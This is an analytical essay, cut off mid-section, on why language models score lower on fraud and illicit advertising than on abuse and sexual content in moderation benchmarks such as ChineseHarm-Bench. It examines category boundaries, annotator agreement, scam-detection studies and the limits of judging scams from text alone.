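| ChineseHarm-Bench, eight large models | Chinese texts from one platform | Platform | Average F1 | Abuse 0.78, pornography 0.72, illicit advertising 0.49, fraud 0.46 |
| Kang and colleagues, Instagram rules | Synthetic English posts | Mostly platform | Average F1 | Hate speech 0.72, identity misrepresentation 0.27 |
| Tan and colleagues, LionGuard 2 on RabakBench | Text in Singapore's languages | General text filter | F1, lower severity level | Sexual content 0.77, insults 0.56, misconduct 0.46 |
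| Wróbel and colleagues, larger classifier | Polish prompts and social media posts | Both | F1 | Sexual content 0.92, crime 0.72, hate 0.67 |
| Chakrabarti and colleagues, CoPE | English texts from open datasets | Platform | F1 | Hate speech 0.91, sexual content 0.89, harassment 0.73 |
| Xue and colleagues, GPT-4o | Dialogues with images | Chatbot | Share detected | Fraud 57%, adult content 48%, hate speech 33%, economic harm 31% |
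| Giakoumoglou and colleagues, OpenAI's service | AI-generated images | Image | Share detected | Sexual content 30%, hate speech 4% |

Sexual content has the most stable rank. It is at or near the top in the Chinese, Singaporean, Polish and English text tests in this table, for both small classifiers and large general-purpose models. The main exceptions are tests that use images or require the model to judge how explicit a text is. People also find the category relatively clear. On Giakoumoglou and colleagues' images, annotator agreement (kappa) was 0.85 for sexual content and 0.61 for hate speech.

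Abuse has no consistent rank across benchmarks, probably because it includes such different things. "You pathetic idiot" is insulting in almost any conversation. "Saw you at the station again today" may be friendly or part of a campaign of harassment, and a reader can't tell which from the words alone. Consistent with this, CoPE scored 0.90 on toxicity, which Chakrabarti and colleagues define narrowly as incivility towards other people in a conversation, and 0.73 on harassment.

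The synthetic posts in Poly-Guard may also make hate speech look easier to moderate than it is. The model that generated them was instructed to include some veiled violations, but also to make every violation clear. None of these tests varies how openly hostile a text is while keeping everything else the same, so the role of implicit abuse remains an inference.

An older English benchmark gives it some support. *DetoxBench* (Chakraborty, Xia and colleagues, 2024) tested eight language models on eight fraud and abuse datasets and singled out misogyny as especially difficult. But the comparison was uneven because the models had to identify the type of misogyny, while the other tasks needed only a yes or no.

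The same benchmark shows how much difficulty can vary within fraud. With a few examples in the prompt, models from the company Cohere detected 98% of fraudulent emails, with a precision of 0.64. Many of the emails were "Nigerian letters" from 1998 to 2007, scams with a very recognisable script. The models detected 85% of fake job adverts, but with a precision of only 0.48. Chakraborty and colleagues had balanced the test so that half the adverts were fake, which means an advert the models flagged was no more likely to be fake than one picked at random.

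Fraud's place in the order is therefore the least certain. None of these other tests scores fraud as a separate category on real social media posts, so they can't show whether models would also get the low scores seen on ChineseHarm-Bench on another platform.

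## Are fraud and illicit advertising harder to define and label?

The line between fraud and illicit advertising is unclear in ChineseHarm-Bench, and a model that confuses the two loses points in both categories. People can also find scams hard to label. In a large study of tweets, annotators agreed much less about scams than about sexual content, although the rarity of scams probably explains most of that difference.

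Hate speech is also hard to define, but ChineseHarm-Bench puts it in the same category as ordinary insults, so confusing the two doesn't lower a model's score. Unclear boundaries probably lower the scores for fraud and illicit advertising, but how much depends on how a benchmark divides its categories.

### The size of the commission

The annotators who checked the texts for ChineseHarm-Bench also wrote down what counts as each violation. Liu and colleagues publish these rules in Chinese, with four for fraud and four for illicit advertising. The table groups their main contents by subject:

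| Subject | Fraud | Illicit advertising |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Part-time or online work that promises high commission or high pay, or exaggerates | Simple tasks, such as liking posts or copying out novels, for a small commission |
| Money | Stock tips, lenders posing as legitimate institutions, fake repayments from investment platforms | Loans with no credit check, credit repair, turning credit into cash, money laundering |
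| Identity and accounts | Posing as police, courts, banks or couriers | Selling accounts, bank cards or SIM cards, and passing identity checks for other people |
| Other | "Free" gifts that require a password or a postage fee | Fake orders for online shops, receiving verification codes for strangers, selling groups of followers |

Job offers appear in both columns, and the main difference is the pay. The rules set no threshold for a high commission. Liu and colleagues don't explain the distinction, but a plausible reason is that high pay for easy work is common bait for victims, while a few yuan for liking a video may be a real wage for helping someone fake their popularity.

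An invented offer might read: "Like and follow videos from your phone. 4 yuan per task, paid daily. Our best members earn 800 yuan a day."

The offer fits the fraud rule because it promises high earnings for online part-time work. Earning 800 yuan a day would require 200 tasks, so the claim may well be an exaggeration too.

The offer also fits the illicit advertising rule, because liking and following are listed tasks, "paid daily" is a listed phrase, and 4 yuan is a small commission. The correct label depends on whether "commission" means the pay for one task or for a whole day, which the rules don't specify.

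The checking procedure might not have settled it either. Each annotator checked one category at a time and kept a text if it matched any of that category's rules, so this offer could have stayed in whichever category the platform had originally put it in. The rule against texts with no clear main category should have removed some offers like this one, but an annotator who had already found a matching rule had little reason to check whether the text also fit another category.

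Loans cause the same problem. A fake bank that advertises "no credit check" matches a fraud rule and an illicit advertising rule.

The four rules also don't match the paper's definition of illicit advertising, which gives unlicensed drugs and counterfeit goods as examples. None of the rules mentions either. The annotators were meant to add a rule whenever a genuine example matched no existing rule, so the 1,000 texts probably contain few advertisements for these products. Most of the texts come from a trade in accounts, fake popularity and ways around financial checks. A low score on them is therefore weak evidence that a model would miss an advertisement for unlicensed sleeping tablets.

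A model without the rules has to infer all this from the category's name. Adding the rules to the prompt raised the eight large models' average score by 0.19 for illicit advertising and 0.09 for fraud, which suggests that the name alone was a poor guide.

Like fraud and illicit advertising, pornography and abuse overlap. One pornography rule covers crude descriptions of women and lists words such as "whore", so a post that calls a woman a whore matches both that rule and the abuse rule on personal insults. Models still scored well on pornography and abuse, perhaps because fewer texts fall into both categories than into both fraud and illicit advertising.

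### One mistake, two lower scores

An invented example shows how much a blurred boundary can cost. Suppose a model sorts the 6,000 texts in ChineseHarm-Bench and makes only one kind of mistake. It labels 300 of the 1,000 scams as illicit advertising, and 300 of the 1,000 illicit advertisements as fraud:

| Correct label | Labelled fraud | Labelled illicit advertising | Any other label |
|---|---|---|---|
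| Fraud | 700 | 300 | 0 |
| Illicit advertising | 300 | 700 | 0 |

The model labels 1,000 texts as fraud, 700 of them correctly, so precision is 0.70. It finds 700 of the 1,000 fraudulent texts, so recall and F1 are also 0.70. The same calculation applies to illicit advertising.

However, this model flags all 5,000 violations and passes all 1,000 permitted texts, so its F1 for telling violations from permitted texts is 1.00. A platform that removes every violation could use it to take down all the violating posts and no others.

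Both scores fall even if the confusion runs in only one direction. If the 300 scams are the only errors, fraud drops to 0.82 because of the missed cases, and illicit advertising drops to 0.87 because of the false alarms.

Without rules, the eight large models averaged 0.46 on fraud and 0.49 on illicit advertising. A model that always recognised that a text belonged to one of these two categories, but guessed at random which one, would score about 0.50 on each. Confusing the two categories could therefore produce averages this low on its own only if the models could not distinguish them at all. That seems unlikely, and the scores on permitted texts show that the models also made other mistakes. Confusion between the two categories probably explains some of the errors, but almost certainly not all of them.

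Anyone with the models' answers could merge fraud and illicit advertising into one category and score the answers again to measure how much the boundary between the two lowers the scores. If the merged category scored close to 0.78, the average for abuse, that boundary would be the main problem. Liu and colleagues don't report such a score.

### When the definition depends on a hidden payment

*CHASM*, a dataset of covert advertisements on RedNote, documents in detail how people label an advertising category with unclear boundaries. Covert advertising isn't illicit advertising, but like fraud, it is hard to label because the author wants to hide the fact that makes the post a violation. For example, a paid promoter can write the same post as a genuine fan.

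Zheng and colleagues collected 4,992 RedNote posts in September and October 2024. They used new accounts so that browsing history wouldn't influence which posts they saw, and they removed posts labeled as sponsored. In the final dataset, 612 posts (12.3%) are covert advertisements, and another 1,127 are hard negatives, which discuss products without being advertisements.

The annotators were five students who used RedNote for more than an hour a day. They had no access to payment records, so they looked for signs of promotion in the text, images and comments. Signs of an advertisement include a purchase link in the comments, an invitation to send a private message, exaggerated praise and a focus on a single brand. Ordinary posts are more likely to mention a product's faults or to compare competing brands.

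Even with a detailed guide, the annotators' initial agreement was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.65. A single annotator was right on 78% of test questions whose answers the researchers had already agreed on. The team then had one person set aside posts unrelated to a product and three people vote on the rest. Accuracy rose to 94%, with less than half the work of having three people label every post.

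The "correct" answers came from discussions among the researchers, who couldn't see the payments either. The 94% therefore measures how often the annotators matched the researchers' judgement. Unpaid fans may have written some of the 612 posts labelled as covert advertisements, and some paid posts may have been labelled as ordinary.

GPT-4o had the highest reported zero-shot F1 of the 15 models, at 0.60. Its recall was 0.84 but its precision was 0.46, so more than half of the posts it flagged were false alarms.

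The prompt may have caused some of these errors, because the models were in effect answering a different question from the annotators. The models had to judge whether a post contained "persuasive content encouraging shopping". The prompt didn't mention payment or disguise, so an unpaid fan's rave review would fit the description.

Zheng and colleagues also tried a longer prompt that listed signs of covert advertising. GPT-4o's precision rose slightly, to 0.48, but its recall fell to 0.67 and its F1 to 0.56. The researchers conclude that more detailed criteria did not help the models match human standards. However, the longer prompt contained nearly the same question and still didn't mention payment, so the experiment doesn't show how well a model would do with the definition the annotators used.

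The F1 is also low in large part because few of the posts are covert advertisements. Ordinary posts outnumber them seven to one, and GPT-4o's scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 13% of the ordinary posts. If half the posts were covert advertisements and the model made errors at the same rates, its precision would be 0.86 and its F1 0.85. The F1 of 0.60 therefore can't be compared directly with a score from ChineseHarm-Bench, where every category is the same size.

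Adding one example of each kind of post to the prompt raised F1 for only 4 of the 15 models. Fine-tuning worked much better, raising Qwen2.5-7B's F1 from 0.421 to 0.756 (with a precision of 0.783 and a recall of 0.732) and InternVL2.5's from 0.403 to 0.590.

Zheng and colleagues discussed why people had disagreed with the models and sorted the errors into four main types:

| Type of error | GPT-4o, zero-shot | Qwen2.5-7B, zero-shot | Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned |
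|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient evidence: the model flagged an ordinary post with no real sign of promotion | 22 | 38 | 6 |
| Missing clue: the model overlooked a sign in the comments or images | 10 | 32 | 14 |
| Language style: the model misjudged the tone | 8 | 16 | 5 |
| Post structure: the model missed, for example, that a post covered several competing brands | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Other | 3 | 6 | 3 |

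Nearly half of GPT-4o's errors were accusations without evidence. Some flagged posts weren't about products; one recommended a novelist. Fine-tuning cut these errors in Qwen from 38 to 6, so the model could learn the boundary from examples even though the prompts had failed to convey it.

Overlooked clues became the most common remaining error, and 12 of the 14 were in the comments. When the researchers retrained Qwen without the comments or without the images, its performance dropped significantly each time. An insult is usually visible from the start, but a seller may reveal a shop's name only when a reader asks, so a post can look innocent when it appears and become recognisable as an advertisement later. Zheng and colleagues therefore argue that a covert advertising label should be able to change as comments arrive.

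### Do people agree less about scams?

If fraud is harder to define than other violations, people who label the same posts should disagree about it more often. Few datasets allow a direct comparison. The largest comes from *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026). Three people labeled each of its 540,000 tweets, all from a single day in September 2022. Annotators also marked scams and adult content in 300,000 of these tweets. They saw only the text.

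Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases in which annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share in which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The table gives the average for eight languages and the results for four countries, along with the number of violations in the random samples of tweets:

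| Sample | Kappa, scams | Kappa, adult content | Scams | Adult tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight languages | 0.25 | 0.71 | 147 | 1,269 |
| United States | 0.25 | 0.66 | 30 | 96 |
| India | 0.62 | 0.75 | 66 | 79 |
| Nigeria | 0.15 | 0.34 | 33 | 36 |
| Kenya | 0.30 | 0.37 | 63 | 20 |

Agreement was lower for scams than for adult content in every language and country, which at first sight is strong evidence that scams are harder to define.

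The comparison is biased against scams, though, because they were so rare. Annotators gave the same answer more than 97% of the time for both categories, mostly by agreeing that a tweet was neither. *Harm is not Universal* (2026), a study of AI-generated images, warns that kappa can mislead for rare categories because it can be low even when raw agreement is high.

In another invented example, annotators handle both categories equally well, recognising 90% of violations and wrongly marking one ordinary tweet in 200. If 1.6% of tweets are violations, roughly the share of adult content in the eight languages, kappa is 0.67. If 0.2% are violations, roughly the share of scams, kappa falls to 0.24. Rarity alone could therefore produce nearly the whole difference between 0.71 and 0.25.

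India, Nigeria and Kenya offer a fairer comparison, because scams there were at least about as common as adult content. Kappa is still lower for scams in all three countries, but the gap narrows to between 0.07 and 0.19. This fits the view of Tonneau and colleagues that scams are both rare and harder to label consistently, though the extra difficulty looks modest. Some of it may reflect the annotators rather than the category, since each country had only three, and agreement on scams was four times as high in India as in Nigeria under the same definition.

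A dataset of Arabic text shows almost no difference. Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *ArabicDialectSafety*, report these kappas for 24,051 prompts:

| Category | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Adult content | 0.89 |
| Fraud and deception | 0.87 |
| Hate speech | 0.84 |
| Self-harm | 0.82 |
| Bullying | 0.79 |
| Harming others | 0.77 |
| Harassment | 0.72 |

Fraud comes second and harassment last. A classifier the researchers trained on these prompts shows a similar pattern. It correctly categorized 98.6% of the adult prompts, 92.6% of the hate speech and 91.5% of the fraud, and most of its errors were among harassment, bullying, harming others and self-harm.

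Two features of this dataset make fraud easy to label. The annotators wrote the prompts themselves, with a particular harm in mind, so nobody was trying to hide a scam. The dataset also has no category for illicit advertising, so fraud has no closely related category, while harassment has several. Zaghouani and colleagues describe a prompt about pushing a colleague on the stairs, which some annotators labelled as bullying and some as harming others.

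The two datasets are consistent with each other. People agree well about fraud when the deception is obvious and no other category fits, and less well when they see only the text of a real tweet.

### Hate speech is disputed too

The definition of fraud can explain the gap only if the definition of abuse causes less trouble. For hate speech, that is doubtful.

In the study of tweets, annotators also labelled each one as hateful, offensive or neutral. The first two labels differ by target, so an attack on a religious or ethnic group is hateful, while the same language aimed at a referee is only offensive. Average agreement across the eight languages was 0.47, above the 0.25 for scams but well below the 0.71 for adult content. Offensive tweets are common enough that rarity affects this figure less.

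*HateModerate* (2023), which tests hate speech detectors against written moderation policies, found similar disagreement, even though annotators were checking whether examples matched a particular guideline. Their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure that also corrects for chance, was 0.52 for hateful examples and 0.81 for non-hateful ones.

Agreement on sexual content is often higher, but it depends on the question, because people can recognise that a passage is about sex and still disagree about who should be allowed to read it. In *Towards Harmful Erotic Content Detection through Coreference-Driven Contextual Analysis* (2023), annotators decided whether single sentences were sexual, and kappa was 0.79. In *Sex, drugs, and violence* (2016), they rated the sexual content of text excerpts on four levels, from none to explicit, and kappa was 0.13.

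Models have the same trouble with finer categories. Majumdar and colleagues gave two models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, the same full Bluesky policy. When Gemma labelled a post "sexual" or "figurative", Qwen often labelled it "porn", and when Gemma labelled a post rude, Qwen often labelled it acceptable. Human annotators agreed well on the same dataset, with a kappa of 0.81. The dataset has no fraud category, so it can't show whether fraud would have caused more disagreement.

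Rules on nudity can also be complicated. In *RuleSafe-VL*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) broke platform policies on nudity, dangerous behaviour and graphic injury into 93 small rules and asked ten models how those rules affect one another, such as when an exception for medical images overrides a ban on nudity. The best model had a macro-F1 of only 0.648. Pornography may still be easy to moderate because most of it is clearly outside these exceptions.

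In a direct comparison of two rulebooks, a model even did better on the advertising one. Kim, Kwack and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment*, tested whether Gemma 4 26B could identify which rules an image broke. With the rules in its prompt, the model had an F1 of 0.571 on the UK advertising code and 0.266 on Meta's community standards. It often reported violations that weren't there. In tests of individual Meta rules, it did so in 40% of cases for hateful conduct, 34% for bullying and harassment, and 3% for adult sexual exploitation.

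The UK code mostly governs legal businesses, so this result provides little evidence about drug dealers or scammers. But it does show that advertising rules are not always harder to apply than rules on abuse.

Kim and colleagues also describe a case in which the definition changed. Before October 2022, the UK's test for a gambling advertisement was whether it appealed more to children than to adults. The new test is whether it appeals strongly to children, regardless of its appeal to adults. An online casino's advertisement with a cartoon mascot was acceptable under the old test but violates the new one, so a label given to it before the change would now be wrong.

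Models score high on abuse in ChineseHarm-Bench even though hate speech is hard to define, probably partly because of how the benchmark draws its categories. Its abuse category combines personal insults, harassment and hate speech, so a model doesn't have to decide whether an attack is hateful or merely offensive, which is the most disputed boundary in this area. But fraud and illicit advertising are separate categories, so each time a model mistakes one for the other, the error counts against both.

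Detection looks much harder on benchmarks that separate hate from offence. When Tonneau and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 on their tweets with no examples or extra training, it found a large share of the hate speech, but with very low precision. Of the 0.5% of tweets that the best specialised classifiers rated most hateful, an average of 38% were offensive but not hateful. Hate speech made up only 0.29% of tweets in this sample, which lowers precision further.

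Researchers could test this explanation by dividing the 1,000 abusive texts in ChineseHarm-Bench into insults and hate speech, merging fraud with illicit advertising, and running the same models again. If category boundaries are the main cause of the gap, much of the models' advantage on abuse should disappear.

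## Can a scam be recognised from its text alone?

Many scams are recognisable from their wording, but some use the same words as honest messages. Annotators of one collection of suspicious messages couldn't judge 29% of them without outside information, such as the sender's address. The lack of such information limits any system that reads only the text, but it explains little of the gap in ChineseHarm-Bench, because annotators confirmed its scams by reading them.

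### When honest and fraudulent messages use the same words

An explicit description of sex breaks a rule against pornography because of its content, whoever posts it. Whether a message is fraudulent depends on facts outside it: whether the offer is true, who sends it and what happens to people who respond. "Earn 6% a year on your savings, paid monthly" can be a lawful offer from a bank or a scam by someone who plans to keep the deposits.

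Suppose 100 people receive exactly the same text about a redelivery fee. Scammers sent 60 of the messages and a courier sent the other 40. A classifier that sees only the text cannot separate the two groups. It is right 60 times if it labels every message as fraud and 40 times if it labels every message as harmless, so no amount of training can raise its accuracy on these messages above 60%.

The same reasoning gives a limit for a whole collection of messages. Let $p(x)$ be the share of messages with wording $x$ that are fraudulent. The best a text-only classifier can do is to choose the more common answer for each wording:

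$$\text{Highest possible accuracy} = \sum_x \Pr(x)\,\max\{p(x),\ 1 - p(x)\}$$

This limit applies to accuracy, and F1 can be higher. Flagging all 100 messages gives a recall of 1.00, a precision of 0.60 and an F1 of 0.75, but it blocks all 40 genuine messages. If only 10 in 1,000 identical messages were scams, a classifier that passed everything would be 99% accurate but miss every scam.

Information beyond the text can raise the limit. Suppose 38 of the courier's 40 messages come from its registered number, and 3 of the 60 scam messages fake that number. A rule that allows messages from that number and flags the rest classifies 95 of the 100 correctly, without any better analysis of the text.

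A scam worded exactly like an honest message can't be recognised from its text alone, so there is a limit to how well text-based detection can work. But scammers rarely copy an honest message exactly, and their links usually lead somewhere else, so we need data to find out how low that limit is.

Missing facts also affect the other categories. Harassment can depend on the history between two people, and a sexual photograph doesn't show whether the person in it agreed to its publication. But an illicit advertisement usually breaks the rules just by what it offers, so missing facts can't easily explain why models score about as badly on illicit advertising as on fraud.

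Missing facts don't explain much of the low fraud score in ChineseHarm-Bench either. The benchmark has few honest messages that resemble scams, so hardly any wording could appear in both, and the highest score possible from text alone must be close to 1. Missing facts matter more in real inboxes and feeds, where honest messages that resemble scams are common.

### Messages that annotators could not decide

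*Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct evidence of how often text alone is not enough to recognise a scam. The researchers collected 2,742 items, mostly screenshots that software converted to text, and labelled each one "scam", "clean" or "uncertain". The third label was for cases that even expert annotators couldn't decide without outside information, such as the sender's email address or the context of a link. A security company then repeated some of the tests on 59,991 items of its own.

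| Source | Scam | Clean | Uncertain | Share uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts asking "Is this a scam?" | 716 | 118 | 436 | 34% |
| Google Images | 300 | 151 | 164 | 27% |
| Screenshots from crowd workers | 279 | 376 | 202 | 24% |
| All public sources | 1,295 | 645 | 802 | 29% |
| Security company's data | 31,081 | 9,374 | 19,536 | 33% |

The 29% is probably too high for an ordinary inbox. People who ask Reddit whether a message is a scam already suspect it but can't tell, so obvious scams and obviously honest messages are less likely to appear there. But annotators also labelled 24% of the crowd workers' messages "uncertain", even though the researchers had asked for legitimate ones. Topcuoglu and colleagues don't report how often the annotators agreed, so another team might have used the "uncertain" label more or less often.

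The researchers asked nine models from Mistral, Meta and OpenAI, all now old, to choose one of the same three labels. With a short prompt and no examples, the best was the one the paper calls ChatGPT 4o1 (apparently OpenAI's o1), with a micro-F1 of 0.641. Adding ten labelled examples to the prompt brought Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to 0.653, the highest score in the study. The weakest model, Mistral 7B, scored 0.47, the same as a program that always answered "scam" would score.

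ChatGPT 4o1 was better at spotting scams than its score of 0.64 suggests. It correctly labelled 92% of the scams, 58% of the clean messages and only 23% of the uncertain ones, where annotators thought the text didn't support a verdict. These rates imply about 980 errors, of which about 620 were on uncertain messages. On the 1,940 messages that annotators could decide, the model was right 81% of the time.

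Other errors occurred even though the messages contained enough evidence to classify them. Llama 3 8B recognised only 2% of the clean messages because it labelled almost everything a scam, whereas annotators had been able to tell that those messages were clean. When the researchers added a list of 12 common signs of a scam to the prompt, such as urgency and unusual forms of payment, the model recognised 65% of the clean messages, but the share of scams it found fell from 98.5% to 81.5%.

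The results for different kinds of scam only partly fit the missing-facts argument. ChatGPT 4o1 found 67 of 92 online shopping scams, one of its lowest detection rates. Topcuoglu and colleagues suggest that these scams can be complex and involve links whose contents aren't immediately available. A shop that never sends the goods can also advertise in the same words as one that does.

But the model also found 120 of 121 package delivery scams, which seem just as easy to confuse with honest messages. This figure measures only recall, and a model that labelled every delivery message a scam would have found all 121. The study doesn't report separate results for genuine courier messages, so we can't tell whether the model could distinguish them from scams.

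### Does outside evidence help?

If a scam's text lacks the deciding fact, one remedy is to give the model that fact. Topcuoglu and colleagues tried this with links. They expanded shortened addresses, treated the 10,000 most popular sites as likely safe and looked up the rest on ScamAdviser, which rates how trustworthy websites are. They then added a verdict such as "Very Likely Unsafe" to the prompt.

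Micro-F1 rose by 0.004 to 0.059 for five of the eight models tested this way and fell for the other three. GPT-4 Turbo's micro-F1 fell from 0.573 to 0.359, and the share of scams it found fell from 83% to 11%. The share GPT-4o found fell from 88% to 49%, although its precision on scams rose from 0.66 to 0.80.

The paper doesn't explain these drops. The models may have treated the lack of an "unsafe" verdict as a sign that a message was safe. That would be a mistake for scams that contain no link, and for those that send victims to a chat or a form on a popular site.

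Link checks also have large gaps. Lu and Butler (2026), in *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million*, collected scam messages posted on Reddit and looked up 31,288 links from them on VirusTotal, which combines the results of more than 70 antivirus engines. VirusTotal had never analysed 22,344 of the links. Of the 8,944 it had analysed, 64% had never been flagged by any engine.

These figures probably overstate how many dangerous links the engines missed. Some links led to legitimate services such as Telegram and WhatsApp, which scammers use to continue a conversation. Software also read the addresses from screenshots, and one misread character would produce an address that nobody had checked. Even so, a moderation system can't count on a useful verdict for every link.

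Another approach is to show the model similar scams that people have already confirmed. *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection* (Chan and Chan, 2026) tested this with GPT-4. The share of honest messages it flagged fell from 17.2% to 3.5%, and the share of scams it missed fell from 7.3% to 5.8%. The added examples contained no facts about the sender of the message under review, so a lack of such facts can't have caused most of the original false alarms.

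This was a preliminary test on synthetic scams, though, and it may have been too easy. In the published samples of the confirmed scams, the words "FAKE LINK" often appear in place of a web address. If the test messages contained the same words, a model could have recognised the scams from those words alone.

### A trained classifier on new messages

Wording that identifies scams in one collection may not do so in another. Topcuoglu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, on 400 examples of each label from a public collection. It had a micro-F1 of 0.59 on 300 held-out items from the same collection but 0.39 on the security company's data. Llama 3.1 70B, without fine-tuning, scored 0.61 on the public collection and 0.60 on the company's data.

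Part of BERT's drop comes from the mix of labels. The 300 test items were split equally among the three labels, while just over half of the company's items were scams. If the company's data had been balanced too, BERT would have scored 0.42, its average recall across the three labels, so most of the drop would remain.

BERT may have learned to recognise where an item came from, a possibility the researchers didn't test. Most of the scams in the public collection came from Reddit, and most of the clean messages came from crowd workers, so a habit of Reddit users could have served as a sign of fraud.

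Llama's steady score is also less impressive than it seems, because a program that answered "scam" every time would score 0.52 on the company's data, only 0.08 below Llama and well above BERT.

### Scams that start as conversations

Lu and Butler's collection shows which kinds of scam models miss most often. It contains 175,430 message exchanges from June 2020 to December 2025, taken from screenshots on four Reddit forums about scams. They divide the scams into two groups:

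- Click-based scams try to get the victim to follow a link straight away. Examples include fake notices about parcels, road tolls and bank accounts.
- Reply-based scams start a conversation and ask for money or personal details later. They include romance scams, fake job offers and "wrong number" messages, such as "Hi Anna, are we still meeting on Saturday?" from someone who has never met an Anna.

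Lu and Butler asked four models whether each text looked like a scam. Meta's Llama 3.3 did best, missing 6.9% of the scams and flagging 0.5% of harmless conversations. GPT-5 missed 18.8% of the scams. A version of Mistral that its developer had fine-tuned on synthetic fraud conversations flagged 60.2% of harmless conversations, which would make it useless in practice.

All four models missed wrong-number scams most often and also did poorly on romance scams. Fake postal and toll messages were among the easiest to detect.

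The missing-facts argument predicts this for scams that depend on later messages. A greeting to the wrong person is harmless until the sender starts to recommend an investment, and a model that sees only the greeting has no good reason to flag it.

Lu and Butler have a different explanation, that fake postal and toll messages follow fixed scripts while conversations vary with the victim's replies. One postal script appears 2,646 times in the collection with small changes. Both explanations could be right, and this test can't separate them because the scripted messages also tend to contain a link and an explicit demand. Researchers could show a model each conversation one message at a time and record when it first flags it as a scam. If missing facts are the main problem, detection should improve sharply once the scammer mentions money.

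The harmless conversations are also too easy to tell apart from scams. They come from Topical Chat, a dataset of chats about general topics, so they don't include the bank alerts, delivery notices or recruiter messages that scammers imitate. Llama 3.3's false alarm rate of 0.5% therefore doesn't show whether it can tell a real delivery notice from a fake one.

Reports of reply-based scams grew by about 100% a year over the period, compared with 57% for click-based scams. If this reflects a real trend in scams, the ones hardest to recognise from their text are growing fastest, but Reddit users may just have become more willing to post conversations.

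### Comparing an advertisement with its landing page

A platform can review both an advertisement and its landing page, the page that opens when someone clicks. *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (Ahmed, Qin and Huang, 2026) describes a system from Meta that does this. An advertisement counts as misleading if the landing page contradicts it, misrepresents its claims or fails to deliver what it promises.

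In this system, one model summarises the advertisement and the landing page separately, in 200 to 400 words each. A second model reads both summaries and the policy, then decides whether the advertisement is misleading. During training, the first model gets a reward whenever its summaries lead the second to the right answer, so it learns to include the details that matter for the decision.

Ahmed and colleagues trained the system on about 120,000 advertisements and tested it on about 2,000 whose labels experts had corrected. The table compares it with an untrained model that received the same material and reasoned step by step, and with a single model fine-tuned on the whole task. The error rates are calculated from the published recalls.

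| Method | Honest advertisements wrongly flagged | Misleading advertisements missed | F1, honest | F1, misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 48% | 3% | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| Single fine-tuned model | 26% | 7% | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Full system | 19% | 7% | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Full system, trained without real misleading examples | 22% | 6% | 0.78 | 0.94 |

The F1 scores for misleading advertisements are high partly because such advertisements are so common in the test. The published results imply that they make up about 77% of it, after the researchers weighted each item by how common it was likely to be in practice. Calling every advertisement misleading would give an F1 of about 0.87. The full system's main improvement over the untrained model is that it flagged far fewer honest advertisements, although it missed about twice as many misleading ones.

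The untrained model was given the landing page and still flagged nearly half of the honest advertisements, so a model must learn how to use the relevant facts as well as have them. Ahmed and colleagues didn't test a version given only the advertisement, so it's unclear how much the landing page helps. Zheng and colleagues ran that kind of test on covert advertisements, and their fine-tuned model did worse without the comments or the images.

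An advertisement can match its landing page and still be fraudulent. A fake investment scheme, for example, can promise 20% a month in both places. The second model is instructed to call a link misleading only if the page is unrelated to what the advertisement promises, so this link would not count. To catch the scheme, the platform would need to know whether the company is licensed or whether earlier customers got their money back.

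### How well do people detect deception?

A model's score on scams is easier to judge next to a human score. The largest set of human results is old and concerns lies in general. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 papers and reports in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths without special training or equipment. On average they were right 54% of the time, when guessing would usually give 50%. They recognised 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths, so they tended to believe what they heard.

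People who read transcripts detected lies about as well as those who heard or watched the speaker. Context helped a little, as judges who had seen or heard the speaker before were right 56% of the time, compared with 52% for those who hadn't.

Many of these were small lies that strangers told for an experiment, and they didn't come with a suspicious link or a request for gift cards, as a scam might. So the 54% is not an estimate of how often people would recognise a scam. It is still a reason to be careful with labels that rest on human judgement, including those in Topcuoglu and colleagues' collection. Their annotators decided which messages looked like scams but couldn't check whether each sender was honest.

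Studies of fake reviews can avoid this problem because the researchers know who wrote each one. For *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (2011), Ott, Choi and colleagues paid crowd workers one dollar per review to pose as guests and write 400 positive reviews of Chicago hotels. They mixed these with 400 five-star TripAdvisor reviews that were probably genuine. Three students judged 160 of the reviews and were right 62%, 57% and 53% of the time. None of them found more than 36% of the fakes, and their agreement was very low (kappa 0.11).

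A simple classifier that counted words, word pairs and types of language was right 89.8% of the time, even on hotels that weren't in its training data. Genuine reviews gave more concrete details, with words such as "bathroom", "small" and "location", while fakes more often mentioned things outside the hotel, such as a husband or a vacation. The students failed to use this evidence, so poor human performance doesn't prove that the deciding facts are missing from a text.

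The clues in a fake's text may depend on who wrote it. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) tested product reviews written by language models. People could tell them from real reviews only 50.8% of the time, and language models did no better.

Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues (2021) found a similar pattern on a live site. In *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?*, they tried to predict which reviews Yelp's filter had removed. Reviewers' behaviour predicted removals very well, while wording was much less useful than it had been for the crowd workers' fakes. The filter may itself have relied on behaviour, so the comparison is probably biased towards behaviour. Still, a platform can see what an account has done before, which a model can't learn from a single review.

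## How much do disguised wording and changing tactics matter?

Missing facts would limit a model even if scammers and sellers of banned goods didn't try to avoid moderation, but many do. They alter words, use insiders' terms and switch to new stories. As far as anyone has tested, these tactics explain little of the gap on ChineseHarm-Bench. Training on disguised examples barely improved the scores for fraud, and people disguise insults and pornography too. New tactics can make a detector trained on old scams perform much worse over time, but a benchmark collected once can't measure that decline.

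### Why sellers and scammers adapt

A removed advertisement earns nothing, so its author has a reason to keep rewriting it until it stays up. Only the intended reader has to understand the result. If a platform removes a share $r$ of posts with a given wording, and a share $u$ of readers understand that wording, the advertisement reaches:

$$\text{Share of readers reached} = (1 - r) \times u$$

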